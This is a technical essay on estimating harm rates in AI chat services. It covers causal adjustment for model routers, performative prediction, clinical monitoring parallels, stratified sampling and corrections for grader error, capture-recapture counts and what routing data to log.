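Suppose the lab plans to add a health button, which it expects to double the sensitive share to 20%, and to install a new router, R\*, that sends every sensitive conversation to B and every ordinary one to A. E\* denotes an average over next year's conversations, so the forecast harm rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%. With today's mix of conversations, the new router would have lowered the rate to 0.19%. The harm rate would therefore rise even though the router had improved, and an analyst who looked only at the deployed rate would probably blame the router. The harm rates in this calculation come from the log, but the 20% is a guess, and people who arrive through a health button may ask harder questions than today's users.

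The figures for a single model also rest on the assumption that users wouldn't react to a change of model, since they take last month's conversations as given and change only the model. If B had answered everyone, some people might have found it too cautious and gone elsewhere. Bottou and colleagues allow a counterfactual question to specify that users don't react this way, but they want the assumption stated and constantly checked against other measures, such as signs of user satisfaction.

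### Which variables to adjust for

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the invented service, one arrow runs from the kind of conversation to the model, because the router reads the conversation before choosing a model. Another runs from the kind of conversation to harm, because sensitive questions are easier to answer badly. A third runs from the model to harm, which is the effect the lab wants to measure. The model also affects whether the user stays. The user's state of mind, which the log doesn't contain, affects both staying and harm. A harmful response can lead to a complaint.

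The kind of conversation affects both which model the router picks and how likely harm is, so it would link the model to harm even if A and B behaved equally well. Statisticians call this link a back-door path. Comparing A and B separately on sensitive and ordinary conversations closes the path, which is why the weighted sum above gives the right answer. In general, the analyst should adjust for anything the router used that also affects harm. For example, if the router sometimes picks A because B's servers are busy, the analyst can ignore server load unless busy hours also bring riskier questions.

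The adjustment has to divide conversations as finely as the router does. The invented router picks at random within each group. A real one might send A only the mildest sensitive questions, and then A's measured 4% would understate the rate it would have had on the sensitive questions that went to B. The analyst would need the router's actual risk score to fix this, because dividing conversations into sensitive and ordinary would be too coarse.

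The adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of request had some chance of going to each model. The planned router R\* would remove this overlap by sending every sensitive conversation to B. The lab would then have no new logs of A handling these conversations, and its 4% figure would slowly go out of date.

### Variables that make the estimate worse

Adjusting for some of the variables in the log adds bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls these variables "bad controls". Many of them are consequences of the intervention.

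Suppose an analyst studies only users who stayed after the first answer, because their conversations are longer and easier to grade. Each model has 10,000 sensitive conversations, half of them with people in acute distress, and graders judge only the first answer. Model A gives a harmful first answer to 7% of the distressed users and 1% of the others, or 4% overall. Model B's rates are 1.8% and 0.2%, or 1% overall. Everyone who gets A stays. With B, the distressed users stay, but 4,000 of the 5,000 others find the answer too cautious and leave. Among the 6,000 who remain, 92 received a harmful answer, or 1.5%. B's measured rate is therefore about 50% higher than its true rate, only because low-risk users left.

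Adjusting for a step by which the model prevents harm can also bias the estimate. For example, B may end a risky conversation early by referring the user to a pharmacist. If the analyst compares only conversations of equal length, the estimate leaves out that part of B's protection. Complaints are a bad control too, because they result from the harm the analyst is trying to measure.

Adjusting for a variable recorded after the router acts doesn't always add bias. If the amount of computation an answer uses depends only on which model gave it, adjusting for that amount makes the estimate less precise but not biased. Some variables recorded before the router acts can also be a source of bias when the analyst adjusts for them. Suppose the router favours B for technically skilled users, and people join the service's test programme either because they are skilled or because they are chronically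 ill and want new health features. Members without technical skill are then mostly ill. They tend to get A and to ask riskier questions, so A looks worse among members than it is. The analyst would do better not to adjust for membership.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose the router relies on a classifier that predicts a 4% harm rate for sensitive conversations if A answers them, so it sends 90% of them to B. At the end of the month, the 10,000 sensitive conversations left with A have a 4% harm rate, exactly as predicted. Across all 100,000 sensitive conversations, however, only 1,300, or 1.3%, have had a harmful response. An analyst who checks the prediction against this overall rate will wrongly conclude that the classifier overestimates the risk threefold.

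A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples of predictions that make their outcomes more likely and less likely. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which makes light traffic less likely. The classifier's warnings are like the traffic prediction, because they lead the lab to prevent what they predict.

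Retraining on the log can make the problem worse. Suppose the router sends 90% of sensitive conversations to B only while their predicted harm rate is above 2%, and otherwise leaves them all with A. After a first month with B in use, the lab retrains the classifier on the observed outcomes, and the prediction falls to 1.3%. The router then stops using B for these conversations, and the harm rate rises to 4%. The next retraining raises the prediction to 4%, so the router starts using B again and the cycle repeats. No prediction can be accurate under this rule, because a prediction above 2% leads to a harm rate of 1.3% and any other prediction leads to a rate of 4%.

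Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1950s result that explains the cycle. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some prediction will come true even after people act on it, provided the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction. That condition fails here because the 2% cut-off makes the outcome jump. If the share of sensitive conversations sent to B instead rose in proportion to the predicted rate, reaching 100% at 4%, then a prediction of about 2.3% would send 57% of them to B and the harm rate would be 2.3%. The classifier would look perfectly accurate, but users would be worse off than under the original router, which kept the rate at 1.3%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change anything.

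It's safer to judge the classifier on the outcome under one fixed action, here E[Y(A) | S = sensitive]. Otherwise, even a careful error margin can measure the uncertainty in the wrong quantity. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a school system that gives extra support to students with low predicted success and then retrains on the results. A simple method for estimating the result of the next retraining gave confidence intervals that covered that result about as often as they should, but missed the system's long-run stable point far too often.

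### What clinical monitoring can teach a lab

Medical statisticians have had to deal with this problem because doctors act on risk scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alarm estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone, and its warnings lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner. Checking the alarm only on patients who got no extra treatment gives a misleading overall error rate, because those patients are mostly at low risk.

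The shortcut can still work if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk, provided that either the doctors' choices depend only on recorded information or the bias from those choices stays constant over time. A lab that monitors only the conversations its router left with A relies on the same conditions.

The paper's simulations also show that doctors' trust in a model can hide its failures. When the model's accuracy fell mainly for high-risk patients, and doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the monitor took much longer to detect the drop because the doctors were treating the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it.

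When applied to real hospital records, the method raised an alarm in late 2020 about a risk calculator for nausea after surgery. The change it detected seemed to have started in May of that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health, so the alarm alone wasn't enough to identify the cause.

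Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, return to the program that predicts hospital readmissions and compare three criteria for whether it still works:

- **Average accuracy:** its high-risk and low-risk labels are correct often enough across all patients.
- **Accuracy by subgroup:** the same holds within each group of patients chosen in advance.
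- **No over-confidence:** its predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks, beyond a set tolerance, for any group.

They tried each criterion with ordinary hospital data and with randomised treatment, and simulated a sudden failure in twelve settings. Among the methods that accounted for doctors' reactions, the over-confidence check consistently detected failure best. One reason is that the other two rely on inverse propensity weighting, which gives extra weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment, and these weights become unstable when overlap is poor. The over-confidence check doesn't use these weights, but it is harder to interpret and can raise an alarm over a tiny group or a flaw that was there from the start.

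Randomising treatment helped less than one might expect, because it sped up detection of failures involving follow-up appointments but slowed detection of those involving ordinary discharge. Doctors gave follow-up appointments less often, so randomising left fewer patients in the discharge group.

The choice of criterion matters for the invented service too. Suppose an update raises A's harm rate on sensitive conversations from 4% to 6% and changes nothing else.

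| What the lab monitors | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of the deployed service | 0.216% | 0.236% | +9% |
| Harm rate if A answered everyone | 0.49% | 0.69% | +41% |
| A's harm rate on sensitive conversations | 4% | 6% | +50% |
| A's actual risk minus predicted risk on sensitive conversations | 0 points | 2 points | New gap |

The deployed rate barely moves, because A answers only 10,000 sensitive conversations. The router is protecting users, so the small rise accurately describes the deployed service. But a lab that monitors only this figure could easily miss the failure until the router breaks and A answers all 100,000.

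A program's labels can create another feedback loop by changing how staff record outcomes. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) suggests describing the ideal experiment and then checking, component by component, how the real data differ from it. One difference it lists is that staff may be more likely to record nausea in patients the program labelled high-risk. In a chat service, graders who can see a "sensitive" label may judge the response more strictly, so the lab should hide the label from them.

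### When flags lead to more flags

Safeguards can also depend on a user's past behavior. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period of few or no violations. A user who meets a stricter filter may start rewording questions to get past it. If the new wording looks evasive, it can trigger more flags and keep the stricter filter in place.

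Suppose 20,000 accounts each have one conversation a week. In the first week, the lab puts a random half of them under a strict filter and the rest under a normal one. Afterwards 40% of the users under the strict filter switch to evasive wording, compared with 20% of the others. In the second week, the lab applies the strict filter to 80% of the evasive users and 20% of those who write plainly, choosing at random within each group. The second week's harm rates depend on wording and on that week's filter:

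| Wording | Normal filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 1% |
| Evasive | 10% | 5% |

The lab wants to know how two weeks of strict filtering would change the second week's harm rate, compared with two weeks of normal filtering. In the log, the 4,400 accounts with the strict filter in both weeks had 172 harmful responses (3.9%), and the 6,800 with the normal filter in both weeks had 168 (2.5%). The strict filter seems to raise the harm rate by 1.4 percentage points.

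That comparison is confounded because evasive writers were more likely both to get the strict filter in the second week and to receive a harmful response. The usual remedy is to adjust for wording. The strict filter lowers the harm rate by 1 point among plain writers and by 5 points among evasive writers. Since 30% of all users are evasive writers, the average reduction is 2.2 points.

But this estimate is also wrong, because the first week's filter influenced the wording. Holding wording fixed leaves out the harm that the strict filter did by teaching people to evade it. If every account had the normal filter in both weeks, 20% of users would be evasive and the harm rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. With the strict filter in both weeks, 40% would be evasive and the rate would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The true reduction is therefore 1 percentage point. The estimate that ignored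 wording had the wrong sign, and the one that adjusted for it was more than twice the true reduction.

The last calculation uses the g-formula, one of the "g-methods" of the epidemiologist James Robins. With F₁ and F₂ for the two weeks' filters and W for the wording, it is:

E[Y(f₁, f₂)] = Σ_w P(W = w | F₁ = f₁) × E[Y | F₁ = f₁, W = w, F₂ = f₂]

The formula weights each kind of wording by how common it would be under the chosen first filter, whereas the ordinary adjustment used the same 30% for both policies.

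*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains another weakness of ordinary adjustment. Suppose some users are determined to get dangerous answers, but we can't identify them from the log. Under the normal filter, the users who try evasive wording are mostly determined ones, while under the strict filter they also include many harmless users. Comparing evasive users across the two first-week groups therefore compares different mixes of people.

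*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) works through the same structure with invented data on a million HIV patients. Early treatment affects a patient's viral load, which then influences whether doctors treat again. The true effect of continuous treatment on immune cell counts is 50.0 cells per cubic millimetre. A regression that omits viral load gives 60.9, and one that adjusts for it gives 42.6. The g-formula gives 50.0, as do Robins's other two methods, marginal structural models and structural nested models. Marginal structural models weight each record by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. Structural nested models estimate the effect of each treatment decision within groups of patients with the same history.

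All three methods need a record of everything that influenced each decision and also affects the outcome. Each treatment must also have been possible after every kind of history. If a lab's policy puts every evasive user under the strict filter, the log has no evasive users under the normal filter, so the g-formula has no data for estimating their outcomes under that filter.

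## Measure harm rates by random sampling, not by counting reports

To calculate harm rates for the invented chat service, we assumed that the lab knows which responses were harmful. A real lab has to find out, and the easiest evidence to get is user complaints and incidents that reach its staff. Complaints are a good way to discover that a problem exists but a poor measure of how common it is, because many harmful responses never lead to a complaint.

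### How a harmful response becomes a complaint

Suppose a service gives 2,155 harmful responses in a month, and users notice half of them. One in five of those users knows where the complaint button is, and one in four of those who know presses it, so the lab receives about 54 complaints (2,155 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25). Then a newspaper article about the service doubles the share of users who know about the button. The lab now gets about 108 complaints for the same amount of harm. If a new safeguard had halved the harm in the same month, the lab would have received about 54 complaints again and seen no improvement.

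Some harms go unnoticed. A user who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot, for example, may never learn that it was wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and some of the breaches seemed imperceptible to users. This method is good for discovering new kinds of failure but not for counting them, because it misses most breaches. If moods worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of the breaches.

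Other users don't report harm because they want it. Someone who asks for instructions for a weapon and gets them has no reason to complain, so reports may be rarest for the worst misuse. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Some Pinterest users don't report forbidden content they were looking for, and the share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

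Safeguards also change the number of reports. If a fallback comes with a notice, users can complain about the fallback, so an oversensitive classifier produces complaints even when nobody gets a harmful answer. If the safeguard is hidden, as one of Fable 5's was at first, users can only complain that the model has got worse. Users whom the lab bans can no longer file reports, and some of those it refuses will leave, so their complaints stop regardless of what the remaining users experience.

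### What drug regulators found

Drug regulators have dealt with voluntary reports for decades. In October 2010 the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa), and by the following August about 371,000 patients had received a prescription. After reports of serious bleeding, the FDA (2011) warned that comparing their number with the number for warfarin, the main alternative, would be of limited value. Warfarin had been on sale for over 50 years and was well known to cause bleeding, so doctors and patients were unlikely to report it. In a trial of 18,000 patients, major bleeding had been about equally common with both drugs.

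FDA officials later called the surge "stimulated reporting" and attributed it to the drug's novelty and to media coverage, according to the trade magazine MM+M (2013). They relied on an analysis of health records that had found no higher bleeding rate with dabigatran than with warfarin, though it did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. The FDA (2014) then adjusted for those differences in a study of more than 134,000 older patients. Dabigatran's rate of major bleeding in the stomach and gut was 28% higher than warfarin's, and its rate of bleeding in the brain was 66% lower. Both the reports and the first analysis of health records had therefore given a poor picture of the risk. The agency suggested that the patients' ages might explain the difference between its two studies.

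It is less clear how often publicity or novelty distorts reports this much. The best-known pattern is the Weber effect, named after a 1984 study of anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain. In textbook versions, reports peak at the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fall quickly. But Weber wrote that reports of mild reactions fell while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may have helped create the peak.

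*The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for the pattern in 334,984 American reports on 62 drugs. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then levelled off. Only six of the 42 drugs with long enough records showed a significant decline after the second year. The researchers did not know how many people took each drug, and a flat count can hide a falling rate per patient if use is growing. But they cite another study that adjusted for use and also did not find the effect. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found it in one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

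The evidence on stimulated reporting is also mixed. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared reports before and after FDA safety alerts. For 43 drugs, they could also test a sham alert, a date five quarters earlier when the FDA had announced nothing. Total reports rose by at least half after seven real alerts and seven sham ones. The paper also lists earlier studies that did find an effect, including one from Italy in which three of four official warnings increased reporting.

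The sham test may have missed a moderate effect, because the sham dates come earlier in a drug's life, when reports are often rising anyway. Each of these two papers has five authors, four of whom also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that mines this database. Publicity can also reduce reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* suggests that German reports on ADHD drugs fell between 2021 and 2022 because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

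An AI lab therefore can't apply a standard discount to complaint counts after a bad headline, or a standard correction for a model's first few months. The size of the distortion varies from case to case, and the lab can't work it out from the complaints alone.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2025, when users complained for weeks that its Claude models had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word.

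The first bug began on 5 August and got much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers. Its reach depended on where and how one measured it:

| Measure of the routing bug | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, from 5 August | about 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
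| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% |
| Users of Claude Code, its coding tool, with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the three bugs had created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Each bug had its own symptoms and affected the platforms at different rates. On the forum Hacker News, someone who used Claude Code through Vertex AI said they had never noticed a problem, which fits the table.

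The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Stickiness can change the number of complaints without changing the error rate. If 1,000 misrouted messages reach 1,000 people, each sees one odd answer and may ignore it. If they reach 50 people, each sees twenty, and many will complain.

Anthropic's tests also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's traffic change.

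Random sampling would probably have caught the bug at its peak but not at its start. Suppose graders would have found fault with 10% of misrouted answers and 5% of the others. A random sample of 5,000 Sonnet 4 requests from the worst hour would have included about 800 misrouted ones, and the five-point gap would have been more than four times its standard error. In early August, a sample of the same size would have included only 40 misrouted requests, too few to tell the gap from chance. Catching the bug would also have required a log of which server answered each request and graders who could spot flaws that Anthropic's tests had missed.

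Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026: a lower default for how long the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. It credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. A lab should therefore keep its complaint button, even though it needs another method to measure harm rates.

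### Grade a random sample of all traffic

The lab should draw conversations at random before a router or safeguard has acted on them, and keep every one in the sample regardless of what happens next. For each conversation, it should record which model was requested, which model answered, any block by a safeguard, and the final response. Graders then judge the response without knowing whether anyone complained. A lab with privacy rules like Anthropic's would need standing permission to read this small sample.

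A random sample of 20,000 of the invented service's million conversations would contain about 43 with a harmful response. That gives an estimated rate of 0.216%, with a 95% margin of about 0.064 percentage points either way. If the lab left out rerouted conversations and sampled only those that stayed with the default model, A, it would get about 0.148%. That is about 0.068 percentage points lower, a difference slightly larger than the sampling margin.

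Blocked requests need two grades. The first is for what the user received, usually a harmless refusal, although refusing someone in an emergency can do harm. The second is for whether the request deserved blocking. Meta's *Precision* describes a similar check on Facebook and Instagram, where the company samples content it has acted against and estimates what share broke the rules.

#### Platforms and tax collectors already do this

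Social media companies call this harm rate prevalence. Facebook (2019) defined it as the share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules, and compared measuring it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate prevalence, the company samples content that people saw and labels it. It had previously reported the share of removed hate speech that its own systems found before users did, which rose from 23.6% to over 97%. But Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this figure doesn't show how much hate speech the company misses. If its systems were first to find 97 of the 100 hateful posts it removed, ten or ten thousand others could still be on the site.

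YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube samples thousands of views a day, and trained reviewers check the videos. For the first quarter of 2021, the estimate was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review the method. He endorsed it in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), though he did not have access to the underlying data.

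These rates also depend on definitions and graders. Google's *Transparency Report* excludes spam from the rate. In early 2025 the rate rose slightly because YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A lab that redefines harm should regrade an old sample under the new definition to separate the effect of the definition from a change in the model. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in the company's next reports. When graders change, having the old and new ones judge the same sample for a while would show how much of any jump in the rate comes from the switch.

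Tax audits are an even closer parallel to the complaint problem. The US Internal Revenue Service aims its ordinary audits at returns that look suspicious, so the audited returns have a much higher error rate than returns in general. For its National Research Program, it audits a stratified random sample of returns and weights the results to represent everyone who files. It also adds an allowance for income that these audits miss.

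### Sample more where harm is likelier

Simple random sampling wastes effort when harm is rare. Graders at the invented service would read 20,000 conversations to find 43 harmful ones, and only about 2,000 of the 20,000 would be sensitive. In stratified sampling, the lab divides the traffic into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each, sampling the riskier groups more heavily.

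Suppose it grades 6,000 sensitive conversations and 14,000 ordinary ones.

| Kind | All conversations | Graded | Harmful in sample | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 6,000 | 78 | 16.7 | 1,300 |
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 14,000 | 13 | 64.3 | 836 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 91 | | 2,136 |

In this sample, 91 of 20,000 conversations are harmful, or 0.46%. This is more than twice the true rate because the lab deliberately oversampled sensitive conversations. To correct for this, the lab weights each conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A sensitive conversation had a 6% chance, so it counts as 16.7 conversations. The weighted total of harmful conversations is 2,136, close to the true 2,155.

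The margin of error shrinks from 0.064 to about 0.054 percentage points. The improvement is modest because ordinary conversations, although much safer, still account for 40% of the harm. The estimate for sensitive conversations alone improves more, since the lab now grades three times as many of them.

Finer strata help more. YouTube sorts videos into four strata by a classifier's risk score and puts videos without a score in a fifth. Barnett's worked example has a true rate of 0.2% and a daily sample of 4,000 views. The safest stratum has 80% of views but gets 52.5% of the sample, while the riskiest has 1% of views and gets 6.4%. The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, which simple random sampling would need about 6,800 views to match. Using nine strata instead of five lowered the error by only 4%, so Barnett considered five enough. YouTube recalculates the allocation daily from the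 previous 90 days of results. Barnett suggested considering a shorter window, such as 30 days, in case rates are changing quickly.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection. In Dobi and colleagues' system, an item with C views and risk score s gets the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small positive number. The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A chat usually has only one reader, so a lab could leave out the first factor. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample to between 6 and 11.4 times what sampling by views alone produced.

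The classifier's score only determines which items graders see. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided every item had some chance of selection. If that chance is very small, however, the estimate can swing widely. Suppose the classifier scores some harmful conversations so low that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. In most months the sample contains none of them, and the estimate is too low. When one is selected, it is weighted to count as 10,000 harmful conversations, and the estimate is far too high. A lab should therefore set a minimum chance of selection, especially for traffic its classifier considers safe.

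### Correct for the grader's mistakes

Grading 20,000 conversations by hand is slow, so labs will often use a language model instead. Dobi and colleagues report that theirs cut the cost more than tenfold and made decisions of comparable quality. But when a harm is rare, a grader that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags.

Take a grader that catches 80% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.7% of harmless ones (its specificity). It flags 0.5% of a random sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Dobi and colleagues offer as an optional correction, gives the true rate:

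true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.5% − 0.3%) / (80% − 0.3%) ≈ 0.25%

In 100,000 conversations, about 251 are harmful, and the grader flags 201 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.3% of the 99,749 harmless ones, or 299, for a total of 500 flags. So the true rate is about half the flagged rate, even though the grader misses 50 harmful conversations.

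The correction for OpenAI's cybersecurity flags used precision, which falls when harm becomes rarer. Specificity doesn't change just because harm is rarer, so a lab can measure it on a separate set of conversations, provided the harmless ones are about as tricky as those in real traffic. Small errors in it matter a great deal:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0.38% |
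| 99.7% | 0.25% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% |
| 99.5% | 0% |

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.3% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 46,000 conversations known to be harmless. Having people check everything the grader flags, plus a random sample of what it passes, usually takes less work. In the example, they would confirm 201 of the 500 flags. If they also read 5,000 of the 99,500 unflagged conversations, they would expect to find two or three harmful ones, each representing about 20 harmful conversations in the unflagged set. The estimate of missed harm would be rough, but checking the flags would remove the false alarms from the count.

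Using the same correction for grader error on every model can mislead if the grader makes different mistakes on each. The grader may catch a blunt dangerous answer from model A but miss a polite one from model B, which makes B look safer than it is. The lab should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it compares.

### When a sample contains no harm

Suppose people carefully read 30,000 random conversations and find no harm. The harm rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of drawing 30,000 harmless conversations is (1 − p)^30,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0001, so the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 10,000. When a sample contains no harm, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A service with a million conversations a month could therefore still have up to about 100 harmful ones a month. To lower the bound to one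 in a million, the lab would have to read three million conversations and find no harm.

If people read only the conversations flagged by a grader that catches 80% of harmful ones, the effective sample falls from 30,000 to 24,000 and the bound rises to 1 in 8,000. Repeated conversations from the same people also weaken the bound. If the 30,000 conversations came from 3,000 accounts with ten each, and harm affects either all of an account's conversations or none, the lab has only 3,000 independent observations and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

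Even so, a clean sample is much stronger evidence than a month without complaints. If users report 1% of harmful responses, zero complaints in a million conversations is compatible with about 300 harmful responses, three times as many as the clean sample of 30,000 allows. The lab would also need to know the reporting rate to calculate that figure.

### Estimate what two channels both missed

Some incidents, such as successful attacks that used the model's help, are so rare that no sample of practical size will include them. If a lab has two separate ways of finding such incidents, it can estimate the total by capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

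Suppose user reports identify 200 incidents in a year, an automatic monitor finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The lab then knows of 320 different incidents. The monitor found 30 of the 200 that users reported, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000, and the lab has missed about 680 of them. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,250.

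The bigger risk is that the channels are not independent. They may both favour blatant incidents:

| Incidents | True total | Users report | Monitor finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 300 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| Subtle | 1,200 | 80 | 90 | 6 |
| All | 1,500 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

Within each row of the table, the channels are independent and the method gives the right totals (120 × 60 / 24 = 300 and 80 × 90 / 6 = 1,200). For the combined counts, it gives 1,000 and misses a third of the 1,500 incidents. The lab can fix this by estimating blatant and subtle incidents separately, if it can tell them apart.

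Dependence can also push the estimate up. User reports might come mainly from the chat app while the monitor mainly watches developers' traffic, so the two lists rarely overlap. If the true total were 600, independent channels would share 50 incidents. If they shared only 30, the lab would again estimate 1,000. In general the true total is

N = φ × (200 × 150) / 30 = φ × 1,000

where φ is the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent channels would have. It is 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A lab can't learn φ from the two lists alone, so it should publish the estimate for a plausible range of values.

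Matching errors also distort the estimate. If staff miss ten of the 30 matches between the lists, the overlap drops to 20 and the estimate rises to 1,500. If the monitor checks conversations because a user reported them, the overlap is artificially large and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither channel could ever detect.

### Questions that random sampling leaves open

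A random sample can represent only the pool it comes from, which excludes accounts whose data the lab doesn't keep and people who have already left. Grading single conversations also misses harm that builds up over many of them. To measure that harm, the lab would have to pick accounts at random and grade a whole month of each account's conversations, where its settings allow it.

Sampling also measures the service only with its current interventions in place. Even a perfect sample doesn't directly show how model A would do if it served every user. To estimate that, the lab has to reweight A's graded conversations, which is impossible if the router sent A no sensitive conversations. Blocked requests raise the same problem, because the main model never answered them and graders can judge only the refusal.

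## Record what the system would otherwise have done

To estimate how model A would have done if it had answered everyone, the lab needs to know how likely each conversation was to be sent to A. The router calculates that probability when it chooses a model. If the software doesn't store it at that point, the lab often can't recover it.

### What to log for each request

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chooses, for example, which story to put at the top of the MSN homepage. For each choice, the system records the context, the action taken, the probability of that action and the outcome. A chat service needs a longer record because several systems act on each request in turn.

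| What to record | What it is for | Why it is hard to rebuild later |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Separating fallback answers from the requested model's own | The text of the answer may not mention the switch |
| Models eligible for the request | Telling a rejected option from an impossible one | Eligibility varies with plan, platform, outages and type of flag |
| Probability of each eligible model | Weighting the outcomes | It depends on the router's exact inputs at that moment |
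| Router and system-prompt versions | Separating new instructions from a new model | Engineers may overwrite old settings |
| Each classifier's version, score and threshold | Working out the verdict under another threshold | The lab may have retired the classifier or deleted the text |
| User's plan and remaining limits | Explaining why a model was unavailable | Limits reset and users change plans |
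| Default shown, and whether the user changed it | Separating preference from habit | Different users may see different defaults on the same day |
| Any override, and the rule behind it | Correcting the probabilities | Many systems keep only the final result |
| Shadow decisions (explained below) | Predicting what a change would affect | The old text and the candidate rule may both be gone |
| Request identifier and random seed | Attaching late grades and repeating the random draw | Nobody can recover a seed that the software didn't save |

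The lab has to store the list of eligible models for each request, because two identical requests in the same minute could have had different options. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that developers can name up to three fallback models. Under the default setting, Anthropic picks the fallback according to the category of refusal, and some categories have none. According to *Fallbacks*, a help page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, these fallbacks work on Anthropic's developer platform but not on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's.

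Existing tools cover the first row of the table. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, has separate fields for the requested model and the responding model. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so outside testers had to search the logs to work out which model had done each task. Even when both fields are complete, they don't contain the probabilities.

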